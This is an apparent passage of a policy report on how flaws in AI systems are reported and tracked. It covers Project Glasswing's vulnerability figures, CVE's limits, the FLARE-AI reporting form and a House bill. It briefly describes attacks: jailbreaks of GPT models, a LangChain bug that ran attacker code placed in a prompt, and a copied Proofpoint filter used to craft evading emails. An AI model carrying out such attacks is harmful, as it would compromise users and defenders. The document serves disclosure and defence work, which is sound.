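OpenAI's practice now looks much like what Lohn and Hoffman recommended. OpenAI says it will "reproduce, mitigate and retest" when someone reports a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. It also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI trains new models often enough to build defences into each one, so the cost of retraining is less of a barrier. But training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of the company's largest runs of that kind, which few other developers could afford.

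### Ordinary bugs that AI finds

AI models have also become very good at finding bugs in conventional software. Programmers can patch these bugs by fixing the faulty lines, so the reasons for delay are different. The clearest numbers come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations its strongest models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger, with figures for 2 November 2026.

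| Status of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed as withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software, can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic has reported roughly 5,080 flaws to them, and the ledger lists 217 of these, about 4%, as fixed. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day shows 629 of 5,087 patched, or about 12%. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, including those not reported to maintainers, which gives well under 1%.

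The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. But even by Anthropic's count, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch.

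Much of the delay comes from checking reports. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent thousands of unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. Aspen Digital (2026) adds that several maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

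AI can also write patches, but those need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of spring 2026 to repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every way to trigger the bug without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Six difficult cases can't establish how often AI patches fail in general, and both models' developers have since released newer ones. Still, the results support Ji and Lohn's point in the CyberScoop op-ed that patches are hard to check.

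Ji is sceptical that defenders have enough time to fix their systems. People in AI policy often say defenders have six to nine months, because that is how far the leading models are ahead of open ones, which anyone can download and modify. In the Claroty interview, Ji treated both the length and the existence of this window as open questions, and said such short timelines were "not compatible" with what defence requires. According to Aspen Digital, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, was only four to seven months behind the leading models.

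Ji's doubts seem justified for the thousands of Glasswing findings that maintainers have yet to confirm or patch. The median time to resolve a flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit is 43 days, up from 32, which is well within six months. But CISA lists a flaw only when there is a clear remedy, so that figure leaves out the time a maintainer needs to confirm a report and write the patch. The listed flaws are also the ones that organisations treat as most urgent, and half of them take longer than the median.

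In their op-ed, she and Lohn look beyond patching and ask leaders to measure how exposed their systems are, test how those systems perform under attack, and shorten recovery times. A water company could do all three while it waits for a patch, or if the patch never comes.

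## Who should receive, share and track reports of AI flaws

A water company waiting for a patch for ordinary software can check the bug's CVE entry to see whether it runs an affected version, but flaws in language models usually have no CVE entry.

### Fitting a model flaw into a CVE record

A useful CVE entry names a product, lists the affected versions, describes one distinct fault and lets readers tell when someone has fixed it. Such an entry is easy to write for the photo viewer's bug but not for the invented chatbot that gives out home addresses.

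Even identifying the product can be hard. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude in *FLARE-AI*, a paper about a new reporting system. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes. People reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as Cursor, and the developer needs to know which of these they used before it can trace a fault. The version can also be hard to identify, because a company that hosts a chatbot can change it without showing users a new version number. An outsider then can't reproduce the failure or tell whether the company fixed it.

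It is also unclear what counts as a single flaw. If 20 differently worded requests all get a chatbot to produce an address, the tester may have found one flaw or 20. The same question arises when a jailbreak works on eight companies' chatbots. A flaw may also never be fully fixed, since a repair might only cut the chatbot's failure rate from 30% to 10%.

Longpre and colleagues count just two CVE entries related to machine learning. One is for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which would run code that an attacker had put in a prompt. That is a conventional bug, with version numbers and a line of code to fix. The other is for Proofpoint's email filter. Researchers used the scores it attached to messages to build a copy of the filter, then studied the copy to learn how to write emails that would get through. The entry gives a date instead of a version number.

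A count of two is far too low if it includes bugs in AI software. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, has a table showing that huntr, a bounty site for such software, had more than 1,500 entries by mid-2025 and linked to CVE. CVE works well enough for the programs around a model, but there is a gap in tracking what the model itself does.

### Extending the old channels or building new ones

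In July 2022 CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether existing security procedures could handle AI. Lohn helped to organise it, but Ji did not co-write the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. In it, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that AI vulnerabilities are often hard to define. For example, someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system, but that is hardly an attack. Even so, the participants thought that CVE, its companion system for scoring severity, and coordinated disclosure were broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. They saw no need for separate processes, but warned organisations not to hand the work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

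The definition of a vulnerability that Musser and colleagues took from the CERT guide supports them. It covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down, and it doesn't require a faulty line of code. But the workshop took place before ChatGPT came out, when most known attacks on AI were laboratory demonstrations and millions of people were not yet using the same few models.

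Participants did want a new, trusted place where organisations could tell each other about attacks in confidence. Several from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but no network for such exchanges existed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on public reports, so it is little use to a company that wants to keep an attack private. Many participants also opposed telling the public about every vulnerability.

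Bieringer and colleagues, by contrast, call adapting existing methods "doomed to fail". They argue that nearly every model is open to the same well-known kinds of attack, so a list of vulnerable models would be of little use to security teams. They would rather record which attacks people actually carry out, and on what sort of system. The system matters because an attack that makes a vision model confuse red with green could be deadly in a self-driving car but merely annoying at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

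Bieringer and colleagues also worry about the volume of reports. An attacker can vary a malicious input endlessly, and each successful variant might count as an incident. Companies now respond to a security incident by bringing together engineers, lawyers and press officers, which they could not do thousands of times a week. The researchers therefore want reports that computers can read and sort. They also propose that organisations collect harmful inputs in "disclosure datasets" and release them in batches, which would give developers time to prepare and material for strengthening the next model.

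Secrecy is another problem, because checking a report may require the model or its training data, which the owner may refuse to share. They propose finding the cause of the failure and demonstrating it on a public model, with an independent body confirming that the public model has the same weakness. They admit that finding the cause may be impossible.

"Doomed" seems too strong. Microsoft has never had to publish the source code of Windows to get CVE numbers for it, and CISA already keeps a list of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Several of the paper's other proposals would just add fields to a form. The argument about volume is better, because people would struggle to maintain a list entry by entry when flaws come in endless variations. That is a reason to catalogue flaws in model behaviour separately, but it doesn't rule out using the old channels to contact vendors and agree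 on publication dates.

### What infrastructure companies would share

In their 2024 infrastructure report, Crichton, Ji and colleagues mostly favour extending existing arrangements. They recommend that the federal agencies responsible for each sector also address AI security through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies in sectors such as banking and electricity already exchange warnings.

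Failures without an attacker, such as wrong or biased output, have no obvious reporting channel. The report sets out two options without choosing between them. Adding these failures to the ISACs' work would avoid duplication and give a fuller picture of the risks. Separate centers could offer more specialised information and let the ISACs concentrate on security. The report's model for a separate center is an aviation safety programme that MITRE operates. Some problems would belong in both places. The report gives the example of bias in a bank's credit scoring, which is a fairness problem but also affects a critical function of the financial system.

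The report also calls for a definition of an AI incident and a threshold for reporting one, but provides neither. If a water company's chatbot told a customer that the tap water was safe during a contamination warning, the company might have to report every such answer, only repeated ones, or only cases in which someone fell ill, depending on the threshold. A low threshold would give analysts too many reports to review, while a high one could keep them from noticing a pattern until someone was hurt. CISA was then working on guidance, and published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025.

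Workshop participants widely agreed that sharing information about AI failures would help, but they disagreed about how to do it. Some wanted formal channels with explicit requirements, and others preferred informal ones such as the AI Incident Database. The report doesn't state how many people held each view, or what Ji thought. Mandatory reporting would be more likely to reveal failures that companies would prefer to hide. It would also be hardest for small utilities, which the report describes as short of money and technical staff.

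Finally, Crichton and colleagues recommend that the sectors consider a central analysis center for both safety and security. It would study where different industries use AI and what goes wrong, using information from any channel. A National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, which the president's science advisers had proposed, could house it. The center would depend on operators' records, so Crichton and colleagues also tell operators to keep logs that show what led up to an incident and how they responded.

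### FLARE-AI

An infrastructure company can turn to its sector, but a member of the public or an independent researcher who finds a flaw may not know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) for such people. They examined 12 existing reporting systems, including AI companies' own forms and those of CISA and the AI Incident Database. They also showed early versions to 49 experts from 32 organisations and changed the design in response.

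The 12 reporting systems had little in common. OpenAI's bug bounty form had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a way to make a flaw public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers passed them to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for the other details a developer needs. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center asked whether the flaw was already public, which recipients said they needed to know to decide which reports to handle first.

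FLARE-AI's form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report is.

| | Someone could misuse it | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
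| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The flaw in the chatbot that gives out addresses would start as a vulnerability, because a stalker could exploit it. If a stalker did, it would become a security incident. Vulnerability coordinators and incident databases need different information, so the form includes only the questions that fit the type of report.

The reporter then enters the affected system and, optionally, contact details. Later fields cover the kind of harm, how serious it is for one person and for society, what happened, how to reproduce it, and whether the reporter plans to publish. The form also shows the developer's usage policies so the reporter can say which one the behaviour may violate. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory, a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail.

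At the last step, the reporter can either only download the report or send it to one or more of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The software suggests recipients based on the earlier answers and can convert the report to a recipient's format. The paper's sample report shows that naming the product remains awkward. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description is mostly about stealing parts of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

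If a reporter answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems the paper compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this. Stopping the report also means the developer won't hear about the flaw through FLARE-AI. Child-safety experts had suggested also accepting a cleaned-up report that named the model and left out the material.

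FLARE-AI is better at delivering reports than at tracking them. By default it does not store them, which protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But this also means there is no central list, and nobody merges 50 accounts of the same jailbreak into one entry. A security team can't look up a flaw the way it would look up a CVE number unless one of the recipients publishes it.

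There is also no evidence yet that the system gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found before, which helped the designers remove confusing terms, but the paper leaves the effect on reporting and repair to future work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demo. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Sean McGregor, who led the study of the Las Vegas contest, co-wrote both this paper and *Mind the Gap*, so their agreement that flaw reporting is broken is less independent than it might seem.

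Ji welcomed the project when it launched, telling WIRED's Will Knight, "I think it's a really good initiative" (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). She agreed with the researchers that existing reporting mechanisms are fragmented and that AI models are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can't see how they reach their answers. "I'm in support of anything that makes AI more transparent," she added. This fits her 2025 appeal to public disclosure in cybersecurity and goes a little further, because FLARE-AI handles individual flaws and not just information about how companies test. But she was commenting briefly on a new project, and didn't say who should run such a system or when flaws should become public.

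Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence PBC and a co-author of the 2023 workshop report, was more guarded. She told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers. But she said such schemes have to manage a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious, and need credible, authoritative organisations behind them.

Both worries are reasonable. Under Project Glasswing, software maintainers have already received reports faster than anyone could check them, and those reports came from only one company's models. FLARE-AI is open to reports from everybody and makes it easy to send one report to ten places, so ten teams could end up investigating the same false alarm. Its structured forms should help recipients sort reports, but they can't establish whether a report is true. Authority matters because a developer can ignore a message from a website more easily than one from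 CERT, which can publish a notice listing the companies that did not respond.

### The House bill

A bill in Congress would have a government agency support AI flaw reporting. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* on 18 June 2026, and it went to the House Science Committee, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the bill. Ross offered a replacement text dated 20 June. The bill was still a proposal when Knight wrote about it on 1 July.

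The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary programme in consultation with CISA. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions, ways to rank flaws by severity, and norms for when to publish them. It would also create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, presents NIST's existing National Vulnerability Database as the model. That database adds information such as severity scores to CVE entries.

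The bill defines a flaw almost word for word as the FLARE-AI paper does, and members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the legislation. The definition covers behaviour that violates a written or unwritten policy on safety or security, even if nobody meant harm and no harm resulted. So the chatbot's addresses would count, and an invented law in a legal answer might too.

The bill is more cautious about incidents, where something has already gone wrong. NIST would only have to gather people to consider a tracking process and assess whether it would be worth the cost. No company would have to report anything, reply to a researcher or fix a flaw, and the bill provides no money. NIST would have to report to Congress on the programme's progress within three years of the bill becoming law. FLARE-AI's leaders told Knight that a public database would still encourage developers to fix problems, because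 users could compare the safety of different systems. It might, but if reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more problems could also look less safe.

Ji's praise in the WIRED article was for FLARE-AI. It was not an endorsement of the bill.

### Government, industry or an independent body

Ji makes her case for government leadership in writing about cyberattacks in general, not AI flaws in particular. She and Lohn argued in the CyberScoop op-ed that infrastructure operators, agencies and companies all need a trustworthy source of information about changing risks. The federal government has traditionally acted as a clearinghouse, collecting intelligence from public and private sources and sending out guidance. AI companies have some reasons to help, such as good publicity and the safety of software they use themselves. But their incentive is to limit their own liability, which is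 different from protecting the country.

The argument applies fairly well to flaw reports, since a developer gains little by telling its rivals or the public what is wrong with its model. In the Claroty interview, Ji gave an example of officials depending on a company for information. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. Ji's understanding was that one was a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the officials were unhappy about relying on Anthropic for updates. She thought this was one reason the government put export controls on Anthropic's models, a decision she saw as knee-jerk.

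Ji was not optimistic that Congress would pass laws on AI, but said it could use its annual spending bills to fund agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that tests AI models. The 2024 infrastructure report had suggested the same body, then called the AI Safety Institute, as a possible partner for separate channels on AI safety. Ji also complained that Congress had still not renewed a 2015 cybersecurity law that protects companies when they share information about threats. She presented much of this as restoring capacity the government had a year or two earlier.

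Ji pointed to the CVE funding scare as a warning. On 15 April 2025 MITRE announced that its federal contract to run the programme would expire the next day. Hours before the deadline, CISA renewed it for 11 months (FDD, 2025), which also kept the CWE catalogue going (Virginia Business, 2025). That August two CISA officials publicly committed to supporting CVE, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025). Ji concluded that Congress and the agencies have to do the dull work of keeping such programmes funded.

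Bieringer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from MITRE's trouble. They considered giving AI security reports to a national government body, but took the scare as evidence of that approach's limits. They also considered insurers, which would have a commercial interest in the data, before settling on an independent organisation with regular audits. It would verify claims, keep companies' secrets and give researchers controlled access. FDD likewise treats CVE's reliance on CISA's money as a weakness. Foreign companies and governments also use the list, but they have no vote in Congress.

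Leaving more of the work to industry has practical advantages. A developer can inspect its own model and change it for every user, while a government office can only pass on the report. Competitors also share warnings through ISACs when they face the same attackers. But a developer that receives, grades and publishes reports about its own product has a conflict of interest, and small companies may lack the staff to take part.

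A government can fund a database without running it. CVE is federally funded, but a non-profit operates it and some vendors number their own bugs. The House bill would let a university or research institution maintain the new database. Ji's argument for government coordination is compatible with such an arrangement, although she has not said whether she would want one for AI flaws. An independent body would still need funding, and *Mind the Gap* does not say who would provide it. Several governments and companies could share the cost, so that one missed funding renewal in Washington would not put the whole list at risk.
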